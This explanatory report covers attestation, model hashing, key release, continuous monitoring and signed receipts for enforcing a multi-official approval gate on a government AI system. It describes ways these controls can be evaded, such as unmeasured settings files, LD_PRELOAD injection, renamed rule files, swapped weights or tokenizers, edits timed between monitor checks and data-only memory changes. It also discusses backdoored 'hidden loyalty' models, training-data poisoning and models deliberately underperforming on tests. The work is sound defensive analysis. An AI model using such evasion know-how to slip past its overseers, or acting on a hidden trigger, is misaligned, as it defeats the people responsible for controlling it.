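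Meta similarly puts the hashes of its AI models and the instructions it gives them in the public log, but shows the contents only to security reviewers who have signed confidentiality agreements. Hess and colleagues also advised Meta to set a maximum delay for publishing new virtual machine software. If Meta cannot publish in time, for example because it is still fixing a security hole, they want an independent reviewer to examine the change and publicly vouch for the result.

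For a classified gate, cleared reviewers who answer to the overseer could read the source in a secure facility, build it there, and publish the hash with a statement of what they checked. A second cleared team could repeat the build and compare hashes, so reproducible builds remain useful even when almost nobody is allowed to see the source. The public would still have to trust the reviewers' judgment of the code.

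Publishing a hash can reveal a secret if the file is short and predictable. Someone who knows everything in the settings file except the threshold could hash five versions, with thresholds from 1 to 5, and see which one matches. Adding a long random string to the file prevents this.

### A matching hash with a threshold of one

This work is wasted if the measurement leaves out something that controls the gate. Suppose it covers the firmware, the kernel, the gate program and the program that runs the model, but the gate then reads its settings from an unmeasured disk. An administrator could change the threshold from 3 to 1, or keep the threshold and replace the five officials' card details with those of five cards she holds. Either change would let one person release a weapon while the hash still matched the reviewed gate. In the toy register described earlier, leaving out the settings file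 gives a final value of 657 whether the threshold is 3 or 1.

Hess and colleagues found this kind of gap in WhatsApp's system. Each virtual machine received a disk of configuration files from its host computer, and nothing measured that disk. One file set environment variables, which are values that Linux passes to a program when it starts. The variable LD_PRELOAD makes Linux load extra code into the program. An engineer with access to the host could have disguised malicious code as one of the release-log proofs on the disk and set LD_PRELOAD to load it, and the server would still have passed attestation.

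The second gap the auditors found was in the tables that tell an operating system what hardware it has. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and the launch digest did not cover them. The auditors described a fake device in a table and used it to write to a memory address of their choice while the machine started. On the agency's server, an attacker might use the same method to change the threshold in memory. Meta now includes the expected hash of the table in the launch digest, and the bootloader compares the table it receives with that hash.

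Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that developers must either measure every piece of data that a TEE loads or treat it as potentially hostile. Meta chose the second option for the environment variables. The system now accepts only a fixed set of variables, with values of up to 50 characters and almost no punctuation. That works because the attack needed an unusual variable, but it would not protect the gate's settings, since 1 is an ordinary number. The gate would need a minimum of 3 written into the program itself, and no such rule could check whether the five cards belong to the right people. Measuring the whole settings file is safer.

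Spina and colleagues give similar advice in their 2026 draft for MITRE about an AI system's guardrails, meaning its standing instructions, filter rules and safety policies. They recommend that the system hash each guardrail file as it loads and compare the hash with a reference value. The hash of the software package covers any rule written into the code, but they prefer separate files because each then has its own measurement. Separate files would suit the gate because when an official retires, only the settings file changes, and the reviewers have a few lines to check. Spina and colleagues also warn that this kind of measurement can miss scripts that AI software often loads or generates while running. That is a good reason to keep such scripts out of the gate.

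In the MITRE draft, the platform vendor sets the reference values for the kernel and monitoring tools, which customers cannot override, but customers set the values for their own applications. This suits the gate less well, because the agency would be the customer and could approve its own threshold. The gate's settings should be among the values that the agency cannot override.

Even a measurement that covers every file can leave out the files' names. Meta's method for hashing model files and instructions took the contents in alphabetical order of file name but ignored the names. Suppose the gate's folder holds "exercise-rules", which requires one approval, and "live-rules", which requires three. An administrator renames the first file "live-rules" and the second "old-rules". The contents are still in the same order, so the hash is the same, but the live gate now requires one approval. The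 audit's summary lists the problem of the missing names as resolved, while its detailed review lists it as unresolved. Meta responded that files hashed this way cannot carry unmeasured code. That doesn't address this attack, which changes only the number of approvals required.

Trail of Bits believes that negative testing, which means deliberately feeding a system bad inputs, could have revealed many of the problems. An overseer could ask for a simple version in which someone changes the 3 to a 1 on a test server, requests a new report and checks that the measurement has changed. They then do the same for each official's card, each restricted command and each file name. Nobody has to read the code to do this. The test can reveal gaps in what the measurement covers, but it can't prove that the measurement covers everything.

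### Proving that the gate needs three officials

Reviewers can still overlook a mistake in code that the measurement covers completely. The five officials can approve or withhold approval in 32 combinations, 16 of which include at least three approvals. A tester could try all 32 in a few minutes. A gate that counts approvals instead of people would pass every one of these tests, but one official could satisfy it by approving three times.

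Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof about every possible input. It starts from a specification, which is an exact statement of what the program must do. For the gate, it might require that whenever the gate releases a command *c* at time *t*, at least three different officials on the roster *R* approved the exact wording of *c* in the preceding hour:

**release(c, t) ⇒ |{o in R : o approved c between t − 1 hour and t}| ≥ 3**

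The curly brackets describe a set of officials, and the vertical bars count its members. An official who approves more than once still appears in the set only once. The faulty gate breaks this rule, so no valid proof exists for it.

It is reasonable to let an AI system write a proof because a separate program, the proof checker, verifies every step. The checker is small enough for experts to examine closely. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if the AI writes nonsense, because the checker will reject it.

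Until recently, proofs of real software took years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with the company Theorem in which the AI model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program many varied inputs to see whether it crashes, and turned them into theorems about every input up to a set size. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian-language news report. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

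EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 starting points in the libraries and inputs under 64 megabytes. They also depend on mathematical models of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Servers with AMD or Intel processors run different machine code, so the agency would need a new proof for its own gate.

More importantly, the theorems mostly concern crashes and memory errors. A gate that releases a weapon after one approval can do so without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) points out that bugs that break the rules of how software should work rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect.

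The same method could probably cover the approval rule, however, because the proofs also rule out failed assertions. An assertion is a condition that programmers write into code and that stops the program if it is false. If the gate's programmers asserted just before each release that three different officials had approved, a proof of this kind would cover the rule. Claude has also proved more than the absence of crashes in at least one case. OpenNET reports that it proved the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a data compression format, meets the format's published standard.

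Proofs about machine code suit attestation especially well. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the instruction set that AMD and Intel processors use. Because the proof concerns the compiled file, nobody has to trust the compiler. If reviewers had such a proof for the gate, they could use the hash of the gate's compiled file as the reference value, and a matching report would identify the file that the proof describes. The proof would still assume that the kernel underneath works correctly. For seL4, a small operating system kernel, researchers have built proofs in layers, from security rules through a specification and source code down to machine code.

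None of this helps if the specification is wrong. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as AI makes proofs cheaper, writing the right specification becomes the main difficulty. The formula above has a serious flaw. It allows the gate to release the same command twice within an hour on one set of approvals, so three officials who approved one strike could get two. A proof checker would still accept that gate. It is also hard to specify which plain-English requests amount to breaking into a computer, so a proof might cover how the gate counts approvals but not how it decides that a command needs them. Still, lawyers can read and argue over a one-sentence rule, while most of them can't do that with the program.

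### Attestation and the NSA's alert list

The NSA's alert list is a good test case because the court had a false description of software that was running as its engineers intended. If the NSA had used attestation from the start, the court would have known which program was running, but not that the program also used unapproved identifiers.

Someone who read the code alongside the court's order could have seen the problem. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Order* (2009) notes that the NSA did limit further analysis to approved identifiers, but that limit applied only after the process had compared the whole list with the incoming records. A hurried reviewer might have found the later restriction and stopped there. An NSA reviewer might also have seen nothing wrong, because the agency's lawyers had allowed the use of unapproved identifiers on records that were not yet in the archive.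 The reviewer would also have needed the list itself, because the code alone would not have revealed that most identifiers on it lacked approval.

A proof would also have depended on the disputed word "archived". If the specification barred the software from comparing unapproved identifiers with any record the order covered, no valid proof could have existed, and the failed attempt might have exposed the error in 2006. If it barred comparisons only with "archived" records, the proof might well have succeeded. The court's best protection would have been to have its own reader ask what "archived" meant before anyone began the proof.

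The error eventually came out through a conversation. Justice Department lawyers attended a briefing at the NSA on January 9, 2009, that touched on the alert list, according to a memorandum the US government (2009) filed with the court. They asked the NSA that day to confirm how the list worked, and the government notified the court within a week.

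## Proving which model weights sit behind the gate

A server can run a gate that reviewers have read and tested and still pass every command to a model that nobody outside the agency has examined. A large AI model consists mainly of weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. The weights are in separate files from the gate's code, so the gate's hash is the same whatever those files contain. Reviewers also cannot read weights the way they read code. Google (2025) calls a model "an uninspectable collection of weights" and warns that an attacker who tampers with them can seriously harm the model's users.

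The model matters because the gate determines only whether a command needs approval, not how the model carries it out. Suppose a staff member asks for a routine check of a server for intruders. The gate treats this command the same way whichever model is behind it. The reviewed model would search the server's records, but a retrained model might go on to break into the outside computer that an intruder used, which the statute forbids without three approvals.

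An administrator can change a model's behavior without retraining all of it by attaching an adapter, a small set of extra weights that leaves the original files unaltered. A check that hashed only those files would still pass.

### Hashing, signing and encrypting the weights

The most direct check is to hash the weights as the server loads them and put the hash in the attestation report. The software that loads the model computes the hash, and the report covers that software too. If the hash matches the one the reviewers recorded, the server loaded exactly the files that hash identifies, provided the check includes any adapter.

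The software must hash the same copy it uses. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load it, an administrator who controls the disk can swap the file in between. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by hashing each file while reading it into protected memory.

Hashing a large model is fairly quick. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) reports hashing a 15 GB model in about 27 seconds. At that rate, a 100 GB model would take about three minutes.

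A publisher's signature adds evidence of where the model came from. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes an industry standard in which the publisher lists the hash of every file in the model and signs the list. NVIDIA signs every model version in its online catalog this way. The list can cover the weights, the settings and the tokenizer, which turns text into the numbers that the model works on. The tokenizer should be included because someone could swap two of its entries and make the model read "simulate" as "launch" without changing any weights.

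A valid signature shows that nobody has changed the model files since they were signed. As with the gate's training version, it does not show that these are the approved files or that the server loaded them. The verifier therefore also needs the hash of the model that the reviewers approved.

Authenticated encryption keeps data secret and detects tampering. Encrypting the weights with a secret key also produces a short tag that depends on every byte. If anyone alters the encrypted file, the tag no longer matches and decryption fails. Spina and colleagues recommend this method for weights because they consider ordinary hashing at start-up too slow for files that can exceed 100 GB. They describe the assurance as equivalent to that of hashing.

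Successful decryption can assure whoever controls the key that the model is the right one, but it gives a court less assurance. The same key encrypts and decrypts, so anyone who has it can encrypt a different model that will decrypt without an error. To an overseer, successful decryption shows only that some key holder prepared the files. Spina and colleagues also want the server to record the resulting hash as attestation evidence. This step is essential for the gate because the hash identifies the model. The argument about delay is also weaker here, since three minutes matters to a cloud company that starts new machines all day but not much to an agency that restarts its server a few times a year.

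### How two different models can share a hash

A badly designed check can accept the wrong model even when the hash function is sound. Gloria Z warns that this can happen if the check does not specify how the weights fit together, perhaps because the developer wants to keep the model's design secret.

Suppose a model has four weights, 1, 2, 3 and 4, arranged in a two-by-two matrix that multiplies its input. If the weights fill the matrix row by row, an input of (1, 0) gives (1, 3). If they fill it column by column, the same input gives (1, 2). A hash of the list of weights is the same for these two different models, so the check must also cover the settings that determine the arrangement.

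Gloria Z is also concerned that the check may happen too early. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, so that the model fits in less memory. If the server hashes the 16-bit files and then quantizes them, the hash does not cover the weights it runs, and an administrator could alter the quantized copy without changing the hash. Sharif's draft proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force cites research in which attackers planted harmful weights in quantized models that still passed standard security checks. The draft provides for signatures on both the original and the quantized weights. Sigstore's *model_signing*, a library for producing such signatures, hashes files and pieces of files, so the publisher has to save the quantized version as a file before signing it.

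Another remedy is to compress the model inside a TEE, which then signs the hashes of the original and the result together. Chantasantitam and colleagues did this with the 15 GB model, and it added 39 seconds to a 13-minute job. The signed statement proves where the compressed model came from but not that it behaves like the original, so any safety tests should use the version the agency will run.

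### A decryption key that only the approved gate receives

A mismatched hash does not stop anything until somebody acts on it. If the weights are encrypted, however, the developer or overseer can arrange for the decryption key to go only to a machine whose attestation report passes. On the 3-of-5 server it would work like this:

1. The developer encrypts the approved weights and gives the agency only the encrypted files.
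2. The agency starts a confidential virtual machine that contains the gate and the program that runs the model. The machine measures both, along with the gate's settings.
3. The virtual machine creates a new pair of keys in its protected memory. It gets a nonce from a key-release service and sends back an attestation report that contains the nonce and a hash of its new public key.
4. The service checks the report against its reference values, which include the reviewed gate and a threshold of 3.
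5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the key for the weights with the virtual machine's public key and sends it. Only that virtual machine has the private key that can open the message.
6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and loads the model. If anyone has altered the encrypted files, decryption fails and the model does not start.

If an administrator changes the 3 to a 1 and restarts the server, the report fails at step 4, and the agency cannot decrypt the model weights. Key release therefore enforces the gate as well as providing evidence of it, even if no judge or committee is checking.

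NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* describes the same basic arrangement for a commercial purpose. A company that has spent heavily on a model wants customers to run it on their own machines without being able to copy it. An overseer would instead use the method to make the model useless without the gate.

In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the developer releases the key only after attestation succeeds. Gloria Z points out that weights loaded before then sit for a time in a machine that no outsider has verified.

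NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists threats that this method does not prevent, including a malicious virtual machine supplied by the model's developer, flaws in the program that runs the model, and a compromised administrator of the key-release service. Reviewers of the gate therefore have to confirm that the approved software never writes the decrypted weights to an ordinary disk or sends them to another machine. The method also fails if the agency already has an unencrypted copy of the weights or controls the key-release service.

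### Attaching safety tests to a particular model

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to attach safety test results to a model's hash. The developer wants to keep the weights secret, and the auditor wants to keep the test questions secret so that the developer cannot train the model to pass them. The design therefore puts both in a TEE that neither side can see into.

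The developer and the auditor check the TEE's attestation report, then each sends the TEE encrypted files. The TEE runs the tests in a sandbox, a restricted area that keeps faulty or malicious code from interfering with the rest of the system. It posts the score to a public log, with a signed statement that links the score to the hashes of the model and the tests.

When the model is later put into use, another TEE fetches that statement and compares the hash in it with the hash of the model it has loaded. If the hashes differ, the TEE shuts down. Otherwise, users receive a signed statement with every answer that links the question, the answer, the model and the test score. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the operator of a self-driving car could use such a statement in court after an accident to prove that the model driving the car had passed its audit.

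The agency's auditor could use the same design to run thousands of routine commands through the model and count how often it broke into an outside computer. The agency would not see the commands in advance, and the server would refuse any model without a published score.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, a kind of TEE without a GPU. They used Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, compressed to 4 bits each, and ran 500 prompts from each of three public test sets. The compressed model answered 51.4 percent of multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 58.9 percent for the 16-bit version on an ordinary GPU. In a toxicity test, the compressed model gave toxic replies to 2.4 percent of prompts and the 16-bit version to 2.6 percent. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap in accuracy to the compression and to a difference in how much text the model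 could process at once.

The prototype was also slow and expensive. It produced 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, compared with the GPU's 202, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the GPU's $0.12. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times is lower because it compares the GPU with an ordinary processor outside a TEE, and using the TEE roughly doubles the cost. Most of the extra cost comes from running without a GPU, and Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with a confidential mode could cut the overhead to about five times.

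### Laminator and PAL\*M

Laminator and PAL\*M come from overlapping research teams and apply the same idea to more than test scores. In both, a TEE performs an operation on a model and signs a statement that links the inputs to the outputs. A statement about training, for example, contains the hashes of the training data, the training settings and the finished model. Laminator handles small classifiers, such as models that sort faces by age or film reviews by tone. PAL\*M extends the method to language models on a GPU.

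| | Laminator | PAL\*M |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Intel SGX, an older kind of TEE, without a GPU | Intel TDX with an NVIDIA H100 GPU |
| Largest model tested | 59 MB | 15 GB |
| Operations attested in tests | Describing training data, training, measuring accuracy, single answers | The same, plus preparing data, fine-tuning, quantization and chat sessions |
| Added time for training | Up to 0.3% | Up to 6% |
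| Added time for accuracy tests | Up to 0.4% | Up to 13% |
| Added time for a single answer | 40% to 3,955% | 84% to 198% |
| Added time for a 50-question chat | Not tested | 4% to 13% |

The table gives overhead as a percentage of the time without attestation for both systems. The PAL\*M paper gives it as a percentage of the total time, so its figures are lower than those here.

Attesting a single answer adds a lot of time in both PAL\*M and Laminator, for different reasons. PAL\*M hashes the whole model again for one question, though a conversation spreads that time over many answers. Laminator's models are so small that signing an answer takes longer than computing it. Duddu and colleagues suggest having the hardware attest once to a signing key, which the software then uses for every answer. By their measured times, that reduces the added time to between 17 and 117 percent. A similar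 approach would suit the gate, which could hash the model once when it loads.

PAL\*M also deals with training data too large for protected memory. The data stays on a disk that the operator controls, and training usually reads the records in random order. A running hash like the one in a TPM register would come out differently each time. Chantasantitam and colleagues instead hash each record together with its position number, multiply the results, and keep the remainder after division by a large prime number *q*:

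**dataset hash = h(record 1, 1) × h(record 2, 2) × h(record 3, 3) × … mod q**

If three records have hashes of 5, 7 and 11 and the prime is 101, the product is 385 and the remainder is 82, whatever the order of the records. Replacing the record whose hash is 7 with one whose hash is 8 changes the remainder to 36. The real prime is 2,048 bits long, which makes it impractical to find a substitute record that gives the same remainder. This calculation added about 24 minutes to a training run of nearly seven hours.

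These statements can form a chain. One might show that the developer fine-tuned an approved model (trained it further on a smaller set of examples) using a particular dataset, and another that the resulting model gave a particular answer. If the agency secretly retrained the model, the retrained version's hash would not appear in the chain.

Duddu and colleagues write that attestation "guarantees the computations done, not their correctness", so someone still has to judge whether the computation was the right one, as with the gate's code. Attestation also relies on the chipmakers. Cryptographers can prove which model produced an answer without special hardware, but this takes about 13 minutes per answer for a language model, according to Asokan's *Towards Verifiable Properties of AI systems via Hardware-Assisted Attestations*.

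### A matching hash does not rule out a hidden loyalty

A model has a hidden loyalty if someone has trained it to secretly serve a particular person. Suppose an engineer trains the agency's model to also search the computers of the director's critics whenever a routine command contains the words "before the weekend". The model otherwise behaves normally. If it already had this loyalty when the reviewers recorded the hash, every matching report means that the loyalty is still there.

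Signatures have the same limit. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from an industry coalition that sets standards for tracing digital content, notes that they help against malicious additions made after signing. They don't protect against anything already in the model when it was signed.

Reviewers can read the gate's source code, but model weights have no readable source. The nearest equivalent is the training data, and a system like PAL\*M could at least show examiners which data the developer used. Poisoned documents would still be hard to find in that data. Sharif cites research in which about 250 of them were enough to compromise language models of various sizes, and a training set can contain many millions of documents. Spina and colleagues say that attestation of the infrastructure cannot detect poisoned training data.

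Tests reveal the loyalty only if they happen to trigger it. An auditor who never types "before the weekend" will see a well-behaved model, and the signed score will accurately report how it did on the test. Schnabl and colleagues also acknowledge that models may deliberately underperform in tests.

Knowing that the model has not changed is still useful, because it stops the agency from passing a review with one model and then switching to a disloyal one. If an engineer confesses two years later that a model was compromised, the saved attestation reports would also show which servers had loaded it, and when.

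### When the model runs on a company's servers

The agency might not have the weights. Many organizations use AI models by sending requests over the internet to the company that runs the model. Gloria Z describes someone who runs an AI assistant in a TEE and confirms that its software is right. The assistant sends its questions to Anthropic's Claude, which runs outside the TEE, so the attestation report does not cover the model that produces the answers.

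If the agency's gate worked this way, its attestation report could show that the reviewed gate was running and which internet address it sent commands to, but not what was at that address. The company could replace the model without changing the agency's report. The threats that Sharif says the draft is meant to address include companies quietly substituting a less capable model.

The remedy is for the company's servers to produce attestation reports as well. Cohere, an AI company, offers a service that works this way. Before sending anything, the customer's software checks the server's measurements against an approved policy, confirms that the encryption key belongs to the attested server, and encrypts the request so that only an attested server can read it. According to Cohere's *Security Model*, the customer's software refuses the connection if someone has substituted different code. The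 gate could make the same check before releasing a command, but the approved measurements would have to cover the weights as well as the program that runs them.

This protects commands that go through the gate, but a staff member with an ordinary account at the same company could send commands directly to the same model. To prevent that, the company's server would have to require a report from the gate too, and reject any of the agency's commands from anywhere else.

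## Checking the gate while it runs and command by command

A server that starts with the reviewed gate and the approved model can be running something else an hour later. A confidential virtual machine keeps the hypervisor out of the gate's memory, but it does not stop an attack from inside the virtual machine. If the code that reads incoming commands has a bug, an attacker might send a command that exploits it, then load an extra program, alter the kernel, or change the threshold in memory from 3 to 1. The launch digest would still match because it covers only the start-up.

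An overseer can get later evidence by having the machine repeat its measurements while it runs, and by having the gate sign a record of every command.

### Measuring the machine every minute

In July 2026, MITRE, with two security companies and the University of Kansas, released *Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft by Spina and colleagues, for public review (MITRE, 2026). Start-up checks are now common, but the draft describes continuous attestation at runtime as "largely undefined". It sorts the evidence into three layers.

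| Layer | What it should establish | Evidence on the 3-of-5 server |
|---|---|---|
| Platform | The hardware is genuine and its firmware is sound | The processor's signed report, firmware versions, debugging switched off |
| Image | The loaded software is what the reviewers approved | Hashes of the kernel, the gate and its settings file |
| Runtime | The system has stayed intact and behaves as expected | Checks of the kernel's memory, new programs, network connections |

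The runtime layer goes furthest beyond a start-up report. One part hashes the table through which programs make requests to the kernel, because an attacker can alter that table to intercept the requests. It also compares the loaded kernel modules with an approved list. Another part monitors the programs and would detect the gate opening a command shell or contacting an unfamiliar address.

A failure in any layer ends trust in the machine at once. The runtime layer can also raise an alert without failing the machine, which gives the operator time to learn what normal behavior looks like. In the draft, the application's operator writes the list of normal behavior. The gate's operator would be the agency, which could list a second route to the model as normal, so the overseer should approve this list as well.

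Spina and colleagues recommend checking every 60 seconds by default, or 1,440 times a day. A thorough check of the kernel can involve gigabytes of memory, so the comparison takes place inside the protected area or next to it, and only a signed verdict leaves. A secretive agency would like this arrangement, but it is less useful to the overseer, because a verdict of "pass" is only as reliable as the software that issued it. Spina and colleagues warn that a tampered or badly configured checker could sign false passes, so they recommend measuring its settings too.

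An attacker can also work between checks. If someone alters the kernel's table and restores it 20 seconds later, a check every 60 seconds has a one-in-three chance of catching the change, and no chance if the attacker knows the schedule. A newly loaded program is easier to catch because its hash stays in the log. The draft lets an authorized outsider demand an immediate check, and if an overseer does this at unpredictable times, timing a change to fall between checks becomes much riskier.

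### Counters and silence

An operator could try to cheat by replaying old passing verdicts in the continuous stream. To prevent this, each verdict carries a counter that only goes up, and the overseer rejects any verdict whose number is not higher than the last. Once the overseer has received verdict 5,000, it will reject a recording of verdict 4,200. The operator can't renumber the recording, because the signature covers the number.

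The operator could also block reports of a breach. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026) concedes that nobody can cryptographically force compromised software to send one, so the draft treats a missing report as a failure. The recommended limit is twice the reporting interval, and by default the machine loses its trusted status after two minutes without a report. The verdicts also go into a public append-only log, where anyone can compare them with what the recipient received.

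This rule is sensible, but it produces false alarms. Whoever controls the host can always switch off the virtual machine or drop its network traffic, but a power cut can have the same effect. An agency that goes offline for ten minutes whenever it wants to do something improper would look much like one with a bad network.

The agency has more to lose from letting the server go silent if the server also loses its keys. Spina and colleagues recommend withdrawing keys after a failure and replacing the machine instead of repairing it. A restart begins a new session, and the recipient must demand a full set of checks before trusting that session. Withdrawing the key to the model does not erase weights already decrypted into memory, so reviewers would have to confirm that the gate's software shuts the model down when permission lapses.

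### Changes that the monitoring misses

Spina and colleagues acknowledge that their monitoring does not detect attacks that change only data, such as a flag that marks a user as an administrator. Changing the 3 to a 1 in the gate's memory is the same kind of attack. It adds no program, does not alter the kernel and opens no new connection, so it would pass all three layers. The draft relies on the quality of the software to prevent such attacks, which is another reason to want a proof of the gate's code.

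The kernel checks also have a gap, because Linux's built-in debugging tools let a privileged user attach code to almost any kernel function without altering the table that the monitor hashes. A system can look for these attachments, and the draft requires any system that doesn't to disclose that.

The monitor also can't detect an attacker who stays within normal behavior, and it doesn't read what passes over permitted connections. A forbidden command sent to the model over the usual connection would look like any other traffic.

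It is not yet clear how well the scheme works. According to MITRE, the working group has not formally tested its list of threats against the catalogs it drew on, and it plans to test the countermeasures on a working system later.

### A signed receipt for every command

Evidence about individual commands can reveal some of what the monitoring misses. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling AI agents, requires a signed receipt for every action, including those the system refuses. The receipt records the action and its details, who requested it, the decision and the reason, who approved it and when, and the outcome. On the 3-of-5 server it could work like this:

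1. The gate creates a signing key in protected memory when it starts, and the attestation report includes a hash of the matching public key.
2. When the gate decides on a command, it writes down the exact wording, the time, its decision, a running number and the hash of the settings in force.
3. It attaches the approvals, each with the signature from the official's smart card.
4. Once the model has finished, the gate adds a hash of the output and signs the whole record.

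The overseer uses the attestation report to check the key, then uses the key to check the receipt. The overseer can check the smart card signatures separately. These are the most valuable part of the receipt because an altered gate cannot produce them. If an attacker sets the threshold to 1 and the gate releases a surveillance command, the receipt will contain one card signature where the statute requires three. A judge could see the violation without knowing anything about memory attacks. An attacker with complete control of the gate could suppress the receipt but could not forge the two missing signatures.

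The receipt has to refer to the settings in force at the time of the decision. *CATP* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents may do, copies the hashes of the policy and the action into the receipt from the log entry made at that moment, and never recalculates them from the current policy file. If a new general counsel takes office in June, a receipt from May should still point to the May roster.

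The record of each command must also be tied to a recent attestation report. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) proposes linking the two with a nonce or a time limit, so that a report from an earlier system start-up cannot be used as evidence for today's command. But *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes sending such a combined record through Veraison, a verifier, and finding a flaw in how its reference code handled freshness.

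A receipt from the gate records what the model returned, which may differ from what happened afterwards. *Notarized Agents* (2026) proposes that the receiving service sign a receipt, because in most existing schemes the signing key is on the operator's side. For example, a telephone company that carries out a surveillance order could sign a receipt for it, and the agency could not secretly edit the company's copy.

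### Proof-of-Guardrail

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest working example of such receipts. It deals with the case where someone using another person's AI agent online cannot tell whether the advertised guardrail is running, and the developer does not want to publish the agent's instructions. The guardrail here is a program that blocks unsafe requests and answers.

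The design puts both the guardrail and the agent in a TEE. A public wrapper program, which contains the guardrail, loads first, and the TEE measures it. The developer's private agent loads afterwards, without being part of the measurement, and every input, output and use of a tool passes through the wrapper. For each answer *r* to a question *x*, the wrapper computes

**d = hash(x, r)**

and the TEE signs an attestation report that contains both *d* and the wrapper's measurement. The user builds the public wrapper, compares its measurement with the one in the report, and checks that *d* matches the question and the answer. This shows that the answer came through that guardrail, while the agent stays secret.

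Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, and ran it as a chatbot on Telegram. To test it, they changed a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a random byte of the report in 100, and the answer shown to the user in another 100. Verification caught every change, as one would expect, since hashes and signatures cover all three. The tests are good evidence that the software does these checks correctly, but they don't show whether an attacker could find a way around the checks.

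The system slowed the agent down by 25 to 38 percent.

| Task | Ordinary server | Inside the TEE | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety check | 0.42 s | 0.55 s | 29.7% |
| Writing an answer (safety questions) | 2.05 s | 2.83 s | 38.0% |
| Fact check | 15.96 s | 20.41 s | 27.8% |
| Writing an answer (factual questions) | 1.93 s | 2.41 s | 24.8% |

These are averages, and individual times varied widely. Producing a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. These delays would not matter for a gate that waits up to an hour for three officials.

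The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary machine that could run the same agent. Most of the difference comes from size, because the TEE has to hold the whole system in memory and so needs a larger machine. Over a year it comes to roughly $1,700 instead of $90, which is trivial for a security agency. (The AI models ran elsewhere, so neither figure includes them.)

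The guardrail itself performed much less well than the proof. For safety checks, Jin and colleagues used Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. It caught 54 percent of the unsafe content, and 59 percent of what it flagged was in fact unsafe. The F1 score combines these two rates into a single number between 0 and 1:

**F1 = 2 × 0.59 × 0.54 / (0.59 + 0.54) = 0.56**

A user could therefore receive harmful text with a valid proof that the guardrail had checked it. Publishing the guardrail also lets a dishonest developer study it and write an agent that evades it. Jin and colleagues warn that nobody should interpret or advertise their system as proof of safety.

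A government gate would share some of the other weaknesses. If the unmeasured agent can run commands inside the TEE, it may be able to bypass the guardrail, so Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the developer's part to text that cannot execute. They also called Llama Guard through an outside company's service, which the attestation report did not cover. In the Telegram version, the signed hash covered only the answer. If a government gate's signed hash also left out the command, the agency could present a genuine receipt for one command as evidence about another.

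### An exact rule behind an inexact list

The 3-of-5 rule is exact, and a mathematical proof can cover how the gate counts approvals. In this respect an approval gate is far more reliable than Llama Guard.

But the gate applies the rule only to commands that it recognizes as restricted. If staff choose "release weapon" from a menu, recognition is easy. If they type requests in ordinary English, something has to decide whether "find out who else has been using this address" calls for breaking into a computer, and that something is a classifier with errors of its own. Suppose staff send 1,000 commands a day, 10 of which fall under the statute. A classifier that caught 54 percent would let four or five through without any approval, and the gate would issue a valid receipt for each. (Llama Guard looks for harmful text, not break-ins, so this illustrates the problem and does not predict the error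 rate.)

It seems better for the gate to check what the model tries to do as well as what staff ask for. The wrapper in Proof-of-Guardrail already covers the model's use of tools. A tool request is more precise than English because it specifies the tool and details such as a network address. The gate can therefore hold any attempt to log in to an address outside the government's range, however innocently staff worded the original request.

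This does not remove the problem entirely, because a tool that runs arbitrary programs can break into a computer under a harmless name, and a network address does not reliably show whether a person is inside the country. The gate could treat every action as restricted unless it appears on a short list of harmless ones, but officials would then receive many more requests. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cautions that approving actions one at a time may invite automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever a machine proposes. Zhao prefers approvals for a defined batch, with the exact details of each action. That could work for a list of named servers, but few legislators would want officials to approve weapon releases in batches.

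### Testing a log for altered or missing receipts

Receipts are most useful when collected, because an overseer can then search months of commands for any that lacked three approvals. The agency would have to keep them in an append-only log, like the one for approved releases. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes the standard method for keeping such a log, which was developed to expose wrongly issued website certificates.

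Suppose the log holds eight receipts. The log software hashes each one, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves four hashes. It repeats the pairing to get two hashes, then a single root hash that depends on every receipt. The overseer saves the root hash. To prove that receipt 3 is in the log, the agency supplies the hash of receipt 4, the joint hash of receipts 1 and 2, and the joint hash of receipts 5 to 8. The overseer hashes receipt 3, combines the result with these three hashes in the same way, and should get the saved root hash.

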